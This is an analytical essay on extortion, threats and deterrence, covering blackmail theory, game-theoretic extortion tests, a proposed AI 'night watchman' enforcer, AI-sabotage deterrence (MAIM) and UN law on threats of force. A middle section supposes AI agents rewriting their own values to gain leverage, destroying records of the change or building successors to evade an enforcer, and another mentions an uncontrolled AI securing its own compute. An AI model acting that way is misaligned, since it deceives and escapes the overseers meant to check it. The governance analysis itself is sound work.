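Asking someone for money is lawful, and publishing a true and embarrassing fact about them usually is too. But asking for money in return for not publishing it is usually a crime. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about how two lawful acts can be unlawful when combined. Neyman's example of the drawings raises the same problem, because a country is allowed to seek a treaty and to permit the drawings, but the night watchman would stop it from linking the two.

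Some people deny that the combination is wrong. Econlib quotes Block and Gordon, who argue that blackmail violates no rights. In their view, the law should allow it because the blackmailer is offering to sell silence, like anything else one might sell. If they are right, an enforcer should ignore the drawings too.

Others object to the link between the act and the demand. In an example from Kiener, someone threatens to report a person's crimes to the police unless the person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes would be legitimate, but it has nothing to do with the trial. This objection covers many cases of blackmail, but diplomacy also depends on linking unrelated matters. For example, a state may concede fishing rights to obtain landing rights for its airlines. An enforcer would therefore have to say which links are improper.

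The legal scholar James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. If the secret is a crime, the claim against the victim belongs to the public, and the blackmailer sells it for private gain. Lindgren's argument explains why a shopkeeper may demand that a thief pay for stolen goods before going to the police, but may not demand extra for keeping quiet. It doesn't explain the drawings, because the United States would not be selling anyone else's claim.

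Nozick returned to the problem in 1974. He called an exchange unproductive if the buyer would be no worse off had the seller never existed, and blackmail is unproductive because the victim gets only silence. This definition relies on the absence test again and has the same difficulties. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, argues that coercion is wrong because of the relationship it creates, an imbalance of power like that between a lord and a peasant. Lovett thinks this also explains what is wrong with blackmail. The explanation fits a blackmailer who can come back for more money every year, but it fits less well when two equally strong agents each have something embarrassing on the other.

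None of these answers gives an enforcer a rule that covers the drawings but still allows ordinary diplomacy. But blackmail laws do show that legislators can forbid using an act as a bargaining chip while allowing the act itself.

### Extortion and trade as moves in a game

Decision theorists have tried to separate extortion from trade without deciding what anyone deserves. In *extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a short game. The extorter can keep the default or make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists. If it resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. With the numbers from the archive example, the outcomes are as follows.

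| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Default: A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B surrenders | 30 | −30 |
| B resists and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| B resists and A wipes the archive | −5 | −100 |

Armstrong's conditions for a threat by A against B are that B's surrender is the best outcome for A but worse for B than the default, and that carrying out the threat is worse for A than either the default or backing down. Extortion also requires that carrying out the threat leave B worse off than the default. In a trade negotiation, both sides keep threatening to walk away, but this isn't extortion because walking away only returns them to the default.

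The conditions are exact once everyone agrees on the default, but people in real disputes often disagree about it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought countries could station missiles in allied territory, as the United States did in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and almost nothing counts as extortion compared with that. The default can also be unclear when two people depend on each other to survive. If one has all the water and the other has all the food, both will die unless they trade, but it is unclear whether an outcome that neither would ever allow can serve as the default.

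Negotiators also try to change what counts as the default. One may say that he is happy with the terms but can't control his army once it arrives, or that his president is crazy and needs some concession. He claims to be warning about what will happen anyway. Armstrong notes that many boycotts by the civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on the default, so calling a demand extortion doesn't show that it is unfair.

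He thinks that choosing some default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. An enforcer could therefore publish defaults in advance so that agents would know when they were breaking the rule, though the defaults would suit some agents much better than others.

A later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, looks at what a proposer gains by following through. Suppose an extorter has twenty targets and one refuses to pay. Burning down that target's shop frightens the other nineteen into paying. A trader who wrecks one deal because the terms weren't good enough gains no such advantage, because the other nineteen will avoid dealing with that trader. So a demand is extortion in the post's sense if the proposer would gain by making it even to a target that was certain to refuse.

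Commenters on the post discuss a dominant buyer such as Walmart. Suppose it spends $1 investigating each supplier, no supplier can charge less than $10, and one offers $10.50. Investigating and buying from another supplier would cost at least $11, but the buyer refuses the offer anyway and publicises the refusal to frighten other suppliers. Armstrong regards this as close to extortion, since a small supplier with only one possible customer can't walk away. A reader disagrees, and the earlier model gives the objection some support, because the buyer has only declined to trade. Armstrong accepts that the distinction between extortion and bargaining largely disappears when there are only two parties and no audience, as with the superpowers in the Cold War.

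Another possible test for extortion is whether the target would gain from being known to always refuse. A trader, by contrast, gains from being known as willing to deal. But under this test, a fairly reasonable demand can count as extortion. Suppose Alice does all the housework and says she will stop unless Bob does half. If she had known from the start that Bob would never do any, she might have gone on doing it all. In that case, Bob would have gained from a reputation for refusing.

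### Agents that come to want the harm

Armstrong's hardest example is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the pictures back to them for a large sum, which is plain blackmail. The case is less clear if the couple merely happened to be in a picture of something else and the photographer charges a fee to suppress it. It is also less clear if the photographer works near popular meeting places without any thought of blackmail, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and have left the trade.

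AI agents could produce such cases deliberately. Suppose A rewrites its values so that a wiped archive is worth 20 to it, a net gain of 15 after the cost of wiping it. A then tells B: "I am going to wipe your archive at midnight, but I will leave it alone for 30." B has the same reason to pay as before. Yet this is not a threat under the leverage test, because A would now wipe the archive even if doing so won no concessions. It is not a threat under the expectation test either, because anyone who knows A's new values expects A to wipe the archive, and A is offering to save it. In Schelling's terms, A has given B a warning, although the new value gives A a reason to carry out the wipe, just as the deposit with a third party did.

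An enforcer could apply the leverage test to the change by asking whether A would have adopted this value if doing so could never win a concession. The enforcer would need a record of A's earlier values and its reasons for changing them. A could destroy the record or supply an innocent reason, such as a need for storage space. It could also build a successor that had the new value from the start and so never changed its values.

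The case of the photographers suggests a further difficulty, because selection could produce the same result without anyone planning it. Suppose some agents happen to dislike archives and collect more payments than the rest. If owners make more copies of the profitable agents, the dislike will spread. After many rounds, the enforcer would face a population of agents that sincerely want to wipe archives, though no one chose that value as leverage.

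Ignoring sincere wishes would create a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Gorr's account of coercion, under which a man acts coercively if someone strongly disapproves of his watching television and he responds by offering to give it up for a fee. Few people would want an enforcer to step in. An agent may have an honest reason to do something its neighbour hates, and paying it to refrain may be best for both.

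Entitlements work better here. If B has a right to keep its archive, A may not wipe it, no matter how much A wants to or why. No such right covers the drawings, so a government that had trained its negotiating agent to enjoy them could get something in return for the agent's restraint.

### How threats divide the gains

Game theory mostly treats threats as moves and sets aside whether they are legitimate. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, reprinting a 1959 lecture) uses the same game for blackmail and deterrence, in which the target can comply or resist and the threatener can accept or punish.

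Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) goes further and makes threats part of every bargain. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these commitments determine the disagreement point, which was fixed in his earlier model. The parties then divide the gains by Nash's rule, starting from that point.

Suppose A makes computer chips, and a supply deal with B would be worth 100 to the two together. If talks fail, A can sell either to a stranger, which has no effect on B, or to B's main competitor, which is less profitable for A and costs B 30. When the parties can transfer money freely, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal adds to the total.

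| A's plan if talks fail | A without a deal | B without a deal | A's share of the deal | B's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to a stranger | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Sell to B's competitor | 10 | −30 | 70 | 30 |

If a and b are the disagreement payoffs of A and B, A's share is (100 + a − b)/2. A therefore does best by making a − b as large as possible, and B by making it as small as possible. Each side would lower its own disagreement payoff by 1 if doing so lowered the other side's by more than 1.

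Selling to the competitor is a threat under the leverage test, because A would choose the stranger if its choice had no effect on the bargain. It is not a threat under the entitlement test, because A may sell to anyone it likes, or under the absence test, because B still gains 30 from the deal. A ban based on leverage would move 10 units from A to B but would not prevent any damage, because in Nash's model both sides understand the situation perfectly and always reach agreement. The benefit of banning such threats has to come from the cases the model leaves out, where talks fail and A sells to the competitor.

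Nash assumed an umpire who would hold both parties to their threats. An enforcer that restricted which threats the parties could choose would also restrict how they divide the gains, even in bargains where nobody carries out or mentions a threat.

### Banning only threats of forbidden acts

A much narrower rule would avoid most of these difficulties. The enforcer could ban only threats to do what its list of prohibitions, or ordinary law, already forbids. This would outlaw threats of invasion, a man-made plague or the destruction of another agent's archive, but not strikes, boycotts, haggling or most tariffs. The rule still depends on a baseline, but that baseline comes from prohibitions the parties have already accepted. It also makes A's change of values irrelevant, because wiping B's archive remains forbidden even if A sincerely wants to do it.

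This rule adds something only when the enforcer can't always stop the forbidden act itself. Suppose the enforcer stops a fraction e of all attempts to wipe archives. If B refuses to pay, it expects to lose 100(1 − e), so it will pay A's demand of 30 unless e is at least 0.7. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with a smaller demand relative to the harm. Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to do so. An enforcer would have to stop at least 90 per cent of such attempts before Bob had no reason to pay. If enforcement were more reliable than that, Alice could ask for less. A penalty for making the demand would deter her even when the demand was small.

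The narrow rule leaves a gap that worries Moorhouse and MacAskill. They acknowledge that the law already covers many threats. Threatening a crime is often itself a crime, and a court may set aside a contract that someone signed under duress, with no reasonable alternative. But the threshold is high. Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if this distresses her. Existing law still allows some threats that would destroy a great deal of value, and they take this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

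The sign is fairly weak, because human legislators have had little reason to look for such a line. People can seldom do enormous harm without breaking some law. Powerful AI agents might do so easily, for example by creating suffering in kinds of minds that no statute protects.

The enforcer could close part of the gap by forbidding more acts, such as large-scale cruelty to animals and to any digital minds that can suffer. The narrow rule would then cover Alice's threat to mistreat animals. This would deal with many of the worst threats, since hardly anyone has a good reason to want the freedom to torture. But the parties would have to agree on which minds can suffer and be willing to give up any cruelty they now profit from.

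Extending the prohibitions does not work when the act harms no one but the target. For example, an AI might want every copy of some old program to survive. Other agents who own copies are free to delete them, so they can charge the AI for keeping them. A general ban on deleting old software would be absurd. The same problem arises with the drawings.

For these cases the parties could follow the model of blackmail law, and allow the act itself but list it in the treaty as something nobody may use as leverage in a negotiation. Each party would then have to foresee which acts could hurt it and get the others to accept a limit on using them this way. This would show its rivals what it most fears, and an agent outside the treaty could use the list to choose its threats.

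## Defensive deterrence and the enforcer's own sanctions

Suppose an enforcer bans threats to do forbidden acts, then tells A that it will confiscate part of A's computing budget if A wipes B's archive. Any other agent that confiscated A's budget would be breaking the rules. The enforcer therefore seems to have made the kind of threat it forbids:

1. A sanction is a conditional harm, announced to change someone's conduct.
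2. The rule forbids agents to announce conditional harms for that purpose.
3. An enforcer that relies on sanctions breaks its own rule.

B has a similar problem. If it tells A "wipe my archive and I will wipe yours", it is also making a threat, though only to keep what it has. Most people would excuse both the enforcer and B, but it is hard to find an excuse that A could not also use.

Under a ban that covers only extortion, the enforcer can threaten an agent with sanctions without breaking the ban if the enforcer has an independent claim to that agent's obedience. But someone has to explain where that claim comes from.

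### Can the enforcer excuse itself?

Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that coercion is compatible with freedom when it hinders a hindrance of freedom. If A locks B in a room, someone who forces the door is only undoing what A did. On this view, a sanction that protects B's archive differs from A's threat because it opposes a hindrance of freedom. The argument does not justify a sanction in the case of the drawings of Muhammad if states are free to publish them. A government that offers not to publish in return for a treaty then hinders nobody's freedom in Kant's sense, and the enforcer's sanction would be the original hindrance. The argument also permits B to threaten A back, with B as the judge in its own case. Kant concluded that people must leave a condition in which each judges their own case and accept a common authority. This is a reason to want an enforcer,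 but not a basis for choosing one.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over the money. An older theory treated law as the same thing on a larger scale, orders backed by threats. Hart thought this left out most of what makes law different from the gunman's order. Laws are general and lasting, and they usually bind the people who make them. Further rules govern how to identify, change and apply them, and officials use them as standards for criticising conduct, including their own.

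Neyman's night watchman would have several of these features, such as its written list of duties and the procedure for amending it. Its sanctions would still be threats, but these features give agents a reason to comply besides fear. However, Hart allowed that a legal system could exist in which only the officials accept the rules. The great powers that wrote the list would be in the officials' position. A small state that nobody consulted, or an AI agent built ten years later, could be closer to the clerk's.

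A simpler reply is to reword the rule so that it binds every agent except the enforcer. The rule would then permit the enforcer's sanctions, just as laws against kidnapping permit prisons. This removes the contradiction, but a gang could write itself the same exemption. The reply also assumes that there is only one enforcer. In one variant of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies, and an American one oversees everyone else. If China tried to invade Taiwan, the American system might try to stop the invasion while the Chinese system tried to stop the American one. Each would have reason to threaten the other, and the rule would not forbid this because both are enforcers.

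One reader of the proposal asks who would oversee the night watchman. Neyman suggests dividing its work among three systems, with one deciding what to do, one checking that the decision falls within the mandate, and one acting on it.

The enforcer could also rely on prevention instead of punishment, as the night watchman does when it tells Russia that an invasion of Poland will fail. The watchman would want to stop the invasion anyway, so in Schelling's terms this is a warning rather than a threat.

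In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which makes an attack less likely to achieve its aim, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with retaliation even if the attack succeeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives arming an ally as an example of denial and threatening economic sanctions as an example of punishment. The essay adds that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment, but that denial may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain.

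Suppose a competitor, C, would gain 40 if B lost its archive, but would lose 5 by trying to wipe it. If the enforcer stops a fraction e of attempts and does nothing else, C will try whenever 40(1 − e) is greater than 5, so the enforcer must stop at least 87.5 per cent of attempts to deter it. If C loses nothing by trying, it will have a reason to try unless the enforcer stops every attempt. An enforcer that cannot do that would need to add a penalty, which again opens it to the charge of self-contradiction.

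Prevention also cannot enforce a ban on issuing threats, because the enforcer learns of the breach only once A has sent its message.

The most defensible enforcer would therefore use prevention where it works and sanctions for the rest, under a rule that openly exempts the enforcer from the ban. The exemption should cover only threats needed to enforce the agreed list. Otherwise, the enforcer could use threats to demand anything.

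### Deterrence and compellence

B's threat might seem easier to excuse than A's because B wants nothing new. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling contrasted deterrence, which is meant to stop another party from acting, with compellence, which is meant to make it act. B's threat is deterrent, while A's is compellent. Someone making a deterrent threat can set the conditions and wait, but a compellent threat usually requires setting a deadline or hurting the target until it gives way, and the target may find it humiliating to do so in public.

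An exemption for all deterrent threats would be too broad. It would cover a thief who threatens, "Report my theft and I will wipe your archive." Agent A could also seize 30 units of agent B's computing budget and then threaten to wipe B's archive if B tried to take them back. The exemption would cover this threat too, because A would be defending the new status quo. An exemption for defence must therefore define what each agent is entitled to defend.

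### Four rules for private agents

Suppose the parties have settled those entitlements. They could still choose among several rules for threats by private agents.

- **No exemption.** Nobody except the enforcer may threaten harm, even to deter an attack.
- **Self-defence only.** An agent may threaten to use the force needed to stop an attack on itself while the attack is under way.
- **Proportionate retaliation only.** An agent may threaten to answer an attack on itself with no more harm than the attack did.
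- **Denial only.** An agent may announce and use measures that make attacks fail, such as backups, armour and interceptors, but may not strike anything else the attacker owns.

| Rule | Fear of a first strike | Protecting an ally | Dispute over who attacked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Only the enforcer can calm it | The ally relies on the enforcer | No private reply depends on the answer |
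| Self-defence only | No help if the first blow is decisive | Forbidden unless the rule covers allies | Both sides claim the exemption |
| Proportionate retaliation only | Helps if the means to retaliate survive | Forbidden unless the rule covers allies | Each reply can provoke another |
| Denial only | Helps if the defences are good | Allows arms and shields for the ally | Defences work without an answer |

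Two parties that would both prefer peace can still go to war if each fears that the other will strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an advanced AI and the human authorities as players in such a game. The game has a peaceful equilibrium and another in which both attack, and the outcome depends partly on what each expects the other to do.

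*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the other side, I the cost of trying, and D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 5, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the prize must exceed 110. Without retaliation, D is 0 and the prize need only exceed 10. Better defences could make up part of the difference. If they cut π to 0.1, the threshold without retaliation would rise to 50, compared with 950 with retaliation.

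A ban on retaliation therefore makes a first strike more tempting unless the enforcer replaces the lost deterrence. A first strike that fails may do little damage, so the proportionate rule would let the victim threaten very little in return, and D would be small. The rule would deter better if it were based on the harm the attacker intended, but intentions are harder to prove.

An agent destroyed in the first attack cannot use the self-defence rule to respond. The parties could extend the rule to imminent attacks, but then if two agents each expected the other to attack, either could strike first and claim self-defence.

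MIRI's example of American efforts to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan shows how the rules would apply to an ally. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about how it would respond, but it implicitly threatens military intervention and severe economic harm. Both self-defence and retaliation, as defined above, would forbid threats of intervention, because Taiwan, not the United States, would be under attack. The parties could add a right to defend others, as the UN Charter does for states, but an agent could then gain a right to make threats by forming an alliance. Under denial only, the United States could arm Taiwan and help it shoot down missiles, but could not threaten targets in China that had no part in the attack.

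Disputes over who attacked first cause the most trouble when agents retaliate. If two agents each mean to return exactly the harm they suffered, but each overestimates that harm by a fifth, the tenth reply would do about six times the damage of the first blow. AI could make such disputes more common. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI attackers could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or operate as a swarm with no clear operator. Even who started a conflict can depend on what each side was entitled to do. For example, a reader of Neyman's proposal asks what the night watchman should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people.

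Deterrence by denial avoids much of this, because defences stop an attack whoever launched it. It may also be the only thing that works against some attackers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a capable AI outside human control might not respond to punishment, since it may not care about sanctions or legal liability and could have secured its own computers and energy. But good defences also protect an aggressor from the consequences of its own attacks, so rivals may fear them.

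### Threatened sabotage of AI projects

States already have to consider such threats without an enforcer above them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one could destroy them. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came too close to either outcome. Under this proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states could escalate from covert interference with training to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. One possible trigger is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement.

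Researchers at RAND called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. Who counts as the aggressor depends on what states are entitled to. If they are entitled to a rough balance of power, a project that would end it is a kind of attack, but if they are entitled to do what current custom accepts, the saboteur is the aggressor. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is now a normal activity, whereas firing missiles at data centres is considered unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger.

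A recent exchange suggests how far apart the parties could be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how human-level AI could affect competition between the United States and China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's options if China is ahead include sabotage and, as the last and most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if anyone attacks its own AI infrastructure. Each side could thus present its threats as defensive, whether they were aimed at a rival's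 AI project or at a saboteur.

In Snyder's terms, wrecking a project is denial because it makes the project fail. A rule permitting all denial would let one state bomb another's data centres, so the denial rule above covers only defences.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do much to stop an AI project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed the projects but did not stop them. To deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, rivals would probably have to threaten punishment against targets unrelated to AI.

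MIRI also finds the proposal circular in its plan to use threats of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would be compellence. States need to see a rival's progress to know when to carry out the threat, but they may not see enough until the inspections begin. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe.

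The threats may not be credible either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so fear of escalation could deter the saboteur. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He fears that the two would watch each other with near-paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

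Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this danger comes from the race to superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lends this some support by arguing that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could tempt states into preventive war even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats can be useful without stopping a project, because a state that has to protect itself against sabotage has less to spend on research. They also think ambiguous red lines can deter, as they seem to have done for attacks on the American power grid. That example is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is unmistakable, while AI research can become automated gradually.

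Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as equally high under mutual threats of sabotage and under a United States race for dominance. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under threats of sabotage, because progress would be slower. But they think the arrangement is stable only while projects remain visible and vulnerable. If projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

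The denial rule would therefore favour one side of this debate. Mazarr wants states to promise not to strike each other's AI projects, and to disperse, harden and duplicate their own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience to deter conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against some hardening, because rivals could see it as a drastic escalation.

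The night watchman would take over the job of stopping dangerous projects. It might disable the same data centres that a rival state would have attacked, but it would act on a list the powers had agreed on, rather than leaving each side to judge the other.

### When the enforcer fails

If the enforcer stopped every attack, private retaliation would add only the risk of mistakes. An imperfect enforcer could also make it unnecessary. In the earlier example, C gives up once the enforcer stops 87.5 per cent of attempts, so at 90 per cent B has no need to threaten C.

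If the enforcer blocks 80 per cent of attempts, C has a reason to try. Each attempt costs B 20 on average, because the archive is worth 100 and one attempt in five succeeds. Suppose B could deter C completely by threatening to do 60 of damage in return. B might then mistake a disk failure for an attack and carry out the threat, and C might do 60 of damage back, for a total of 120. Allowing the threat therefore reduces total harm only if such a mistaken exchange is less than one sixth as likely as an attempt by C would be without the threat. The enforcer could also penalise C after a successful attack, which would deter C without leaving B to decide who was responsible. Private retaliation is therefore most useful when the enforcer can neither prevent an attack nor punish it afterwards.

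In the worst case, the enforcer fails completely, for example through sabotage or corruption. Every agent would then need protection at once, and those that had given up the means to retaliate could not quickly rebuild them. The parties might therefore allow a standby threat, such as "if the enforcer does not respond to an attack within an hour, I will". This threat has no effect while the enforcer works, but an agent that wants an excuse to use force would have a reason to delay the enforcer's response, so another body would have to confirm that the enforcer had failed.

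An enforcer may also deliberately leave gaps in its protection. Neyman accepts that the treaty might need an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because China might not sign without one. If the treaty still prohibited the United States from threatening to defend Taiwan, Taiwan would lose its existing protection and get nothing in return. A treaty should therefore ban defensive threats only where the enforcer has a duty to protect the target of the attack.

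## The UN Charter's ban on threats of force

Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter has required members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Nearly every state is a member, so this is the closest thing to a universal ban on threats. According to *Threats of Force and International Law* (Kleczkowska, 2023), states treated threats of war as an ordinary tool of policy before the Charter.

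The ban has two exceptions. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or others if an armed attack occurs, until the UN Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The Council can also authorise force. The time limit in Article 51 is much like the limit on the standby threat, which private agents may use only while the enforcer has failed to act.

The article covers only force, so a state doesn't break it by threatening to impose a tariff or publish offensive drawings. Delegates drafting the Charter at San Francisco rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend it to economic measures. The article goes further than a ban on extortion in one respect, because, as Kleczkowska points out, it doesn't require a demand. A state can break it by announcing an invasion without asking for anything.

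### The court's test

The UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) said that any threat of force is illegal if using that force would be illegal. A state therefore may not threaten force to take territory or to make another state follow a particular political or economic course. None of the states that took part in the proceedings suggested that threatening illegal force could be lawful.

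This matches the narrow rule considered earlier for AI agents, which bans only threats of forbidden acts. The test doesn't require a theory of fair bargaining, but it does require settled law on the use of force.

It also leaves open how early a threat may be made. In *Prohibition of Threats of Force* (2023), Kleczkowska argues that a threat is lawful only once the grounds for using force exist. She reads Article 51 as allowing self-defence only after an armed attack, so on her view a state may not threaten to defend itself before one. This would outlaw most deterrence, because a deterrent threat has to come before the attack it is meant to prevent. The court's wording suggests otherwise. The court considered a state that signals it would use force "if certain events occur", and asked whether that force would be lawful. Under this version, B may announce in advance that it will respond proportionately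 to an attack.

### What the court left open on deterrence

Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat, but the court did not accept this as a general rule. It agreed that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible, but held that the legality of deterrence depends on how a state intends to use them. The threat would be unlawful if the state planned to attack another state's territory, or to defend itself in a way that was bound to be unnecessary or disproportionate. The court noted that many states had relied on deterrence for years, but it did not rule on any country's policy.

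The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear threats, and by eleven votes to three that no rule bans them completely. They split seven to seven on the main answer, which passed on the president's casting vote. Under that answer, threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the court could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

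The seven judges who voted against this answer held different views. Three had also voted against the finding that there is no complete ban. Judge Stephen Schwebel, by contrast, gave great weight to what the nuclear powers do in practice. In his dissent, which the disarmament group LASG has republished, he wrote that deterrence inherently involves a threat of possible use, and that the states practising it include all five permanent members of the Security Council.

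The undecided case matters most for deterrence, because a state has the strongest reason to use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part II* applies the law to several past nuclear threats and observes that it is often unclear whether such threats are legal.

States have tried more explicit bans. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, and in a protocol to it the five main nuclear powers promised not to use or threaten to use these weapons against its members. But the court recounts that they attached conditions, to which no member objected. The United States and Britain said they could reconsider if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear power, and France reserved its full right of self-defence.

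The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids its parties ever to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for self-defence. More than 70 states have joined, but no NATO member and none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has done so. In 2020, NATO said that the treaty would not change its members' legal obligations. In 2022, the parties condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit", but did not name Russia, which had hinted at nuclear use during its invasion of Ukraine.

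### What tribunals have accepted as a threat

International tribunals have rarely had to decide whether something was a threat of force. The first important case concerned the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, where Albanian guns fired towards British cruisers in 1946. Britain later sent warships through with their crews at action stations, and two of the ships hit mines. Britain then swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission, under the protection of a large naval force. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held that the passage was lawful, though it accepted that Britain had wanted to show enough force to discourage Albania from firing again. It held that the minesweeping violated Albania's sovereignty, but did not consider it a show of force meant to put political pressure on Albania.

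In 1986, the court ruled on Nicaragua's complaints against the United States, which had mined the country's harbours and armed rebels against its government. The court found that the United States had broken the law in several ways, but it was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders were an unlawful threat. It also said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one.

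Guyana won a clearer ruling against Suriname in 2007. In 2000, Surinamese patrol boats had approached an oil rig working for a Guyanese licence holder in waters that both countries claimed. The crews ordered the rig to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences, and it left. Suriname called this law enforcement, but an arbitral tribunal found that it was closer to a threat of military action and broke the Charter. The tribunal awarded Guyana no compensation because it considered a declaration of the breach enough.

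Three cases are too few to establish a firm rule, but the tribunals were more willing to condemn an ultimatum than a display of strength. An AI agent that built a device for wiping archives and tested it near B's servers could probably cite the Nicaragua judgment in its defense. If it also gave B twelve hours to pay, the Guyana ruling would count against it.

### How states respond to threats

Nikolas Stürchler's 2007 book *The Threat of Force in International Law* examines much more state practice than courts have considered. It separates open threats to extract concessions from demonstrations of force and from threats made in reply to other threats. Kleczkowska's survey counts only what a state or international organisation has called a threat of force. She finds that states do report threats, especially to the Security Council, but international bodies seldom do more than acknowledge the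 report. Condemnation is rare, and some organisations have even backed threats as a useful tool of diplomacy.

This method avoids guessing what states consider a threat, but it leaves out cases where the target gives in quietly. It also can't count the threats that states decided not to make because of the ban. The survey is therefore better evidence about how institutions respond than about how often states obey.

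Governments and the Security Council sometimes don't invoke the ban even when threats are public. In 2017, North Korea promised merciless "physical action", and Donald Trump answered that further North Korean threats would meet with "fire and fury". The Security Council adopted two resolutions during the crisis that tightened its sanctions on North Korea, but Kleczkowska notes that neither mentioned the ban on threats, and that neither government accused the other of breaking Article 2(4).

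From October 1998, NATO threatened Yugoslavia with air strikes over its conduct in Kosovo, and it later tried to make the government accept a peace agreement. When Yugoslavia refused to sign, NATO bombed it for 78 days. Several members tried to justify the bombing legally, for example by citing the need to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but Kleczkowska finds that none offered a legal justification for the threats. She considers both the threats and the bombing unlawful. An agreement signed under such a threat would have been void, so Yugoslavia could have challenged it later.

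Her other main example is harder to reconcile with a strict ban. In October 1994, three years after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq moved between 40,000 and 50,000 soldiers to within about 30 miles of the border, apparently to get UN sanctions lifted. The United States prepared at least 36,000 troops to respond, and Iraq withdrew without getting any sanctions relief. Kleczkowska concludes that the American deployment was itself an unlawful threat, because the Security Council hadn't authorised it, Kuwait had appealed to the Council instead of claiming collective self-defence, and an Iraqi threat was not yet an armed attack.

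The facts are disputed. A British representative told the Council that the coalition had responded to a request from Kuwait, but didn't say what Kuwait had requested. Iraq may have been bluffing, or the American troops may have prevented a second invasion. If they did, the strict reading would have forbidden the threat that prevented it, and left Kuwait to rely on an enforcer that might not have acted in time.

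### Threats in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump refused to rule out using military force to gain control of the Panama Canal and Greenland. After he said in his inaugural address that the United States would take back the canal, Panama complained to the UN secretary-general and cited the Charter's ban on threats. The Security Council did not condemn the remarks.

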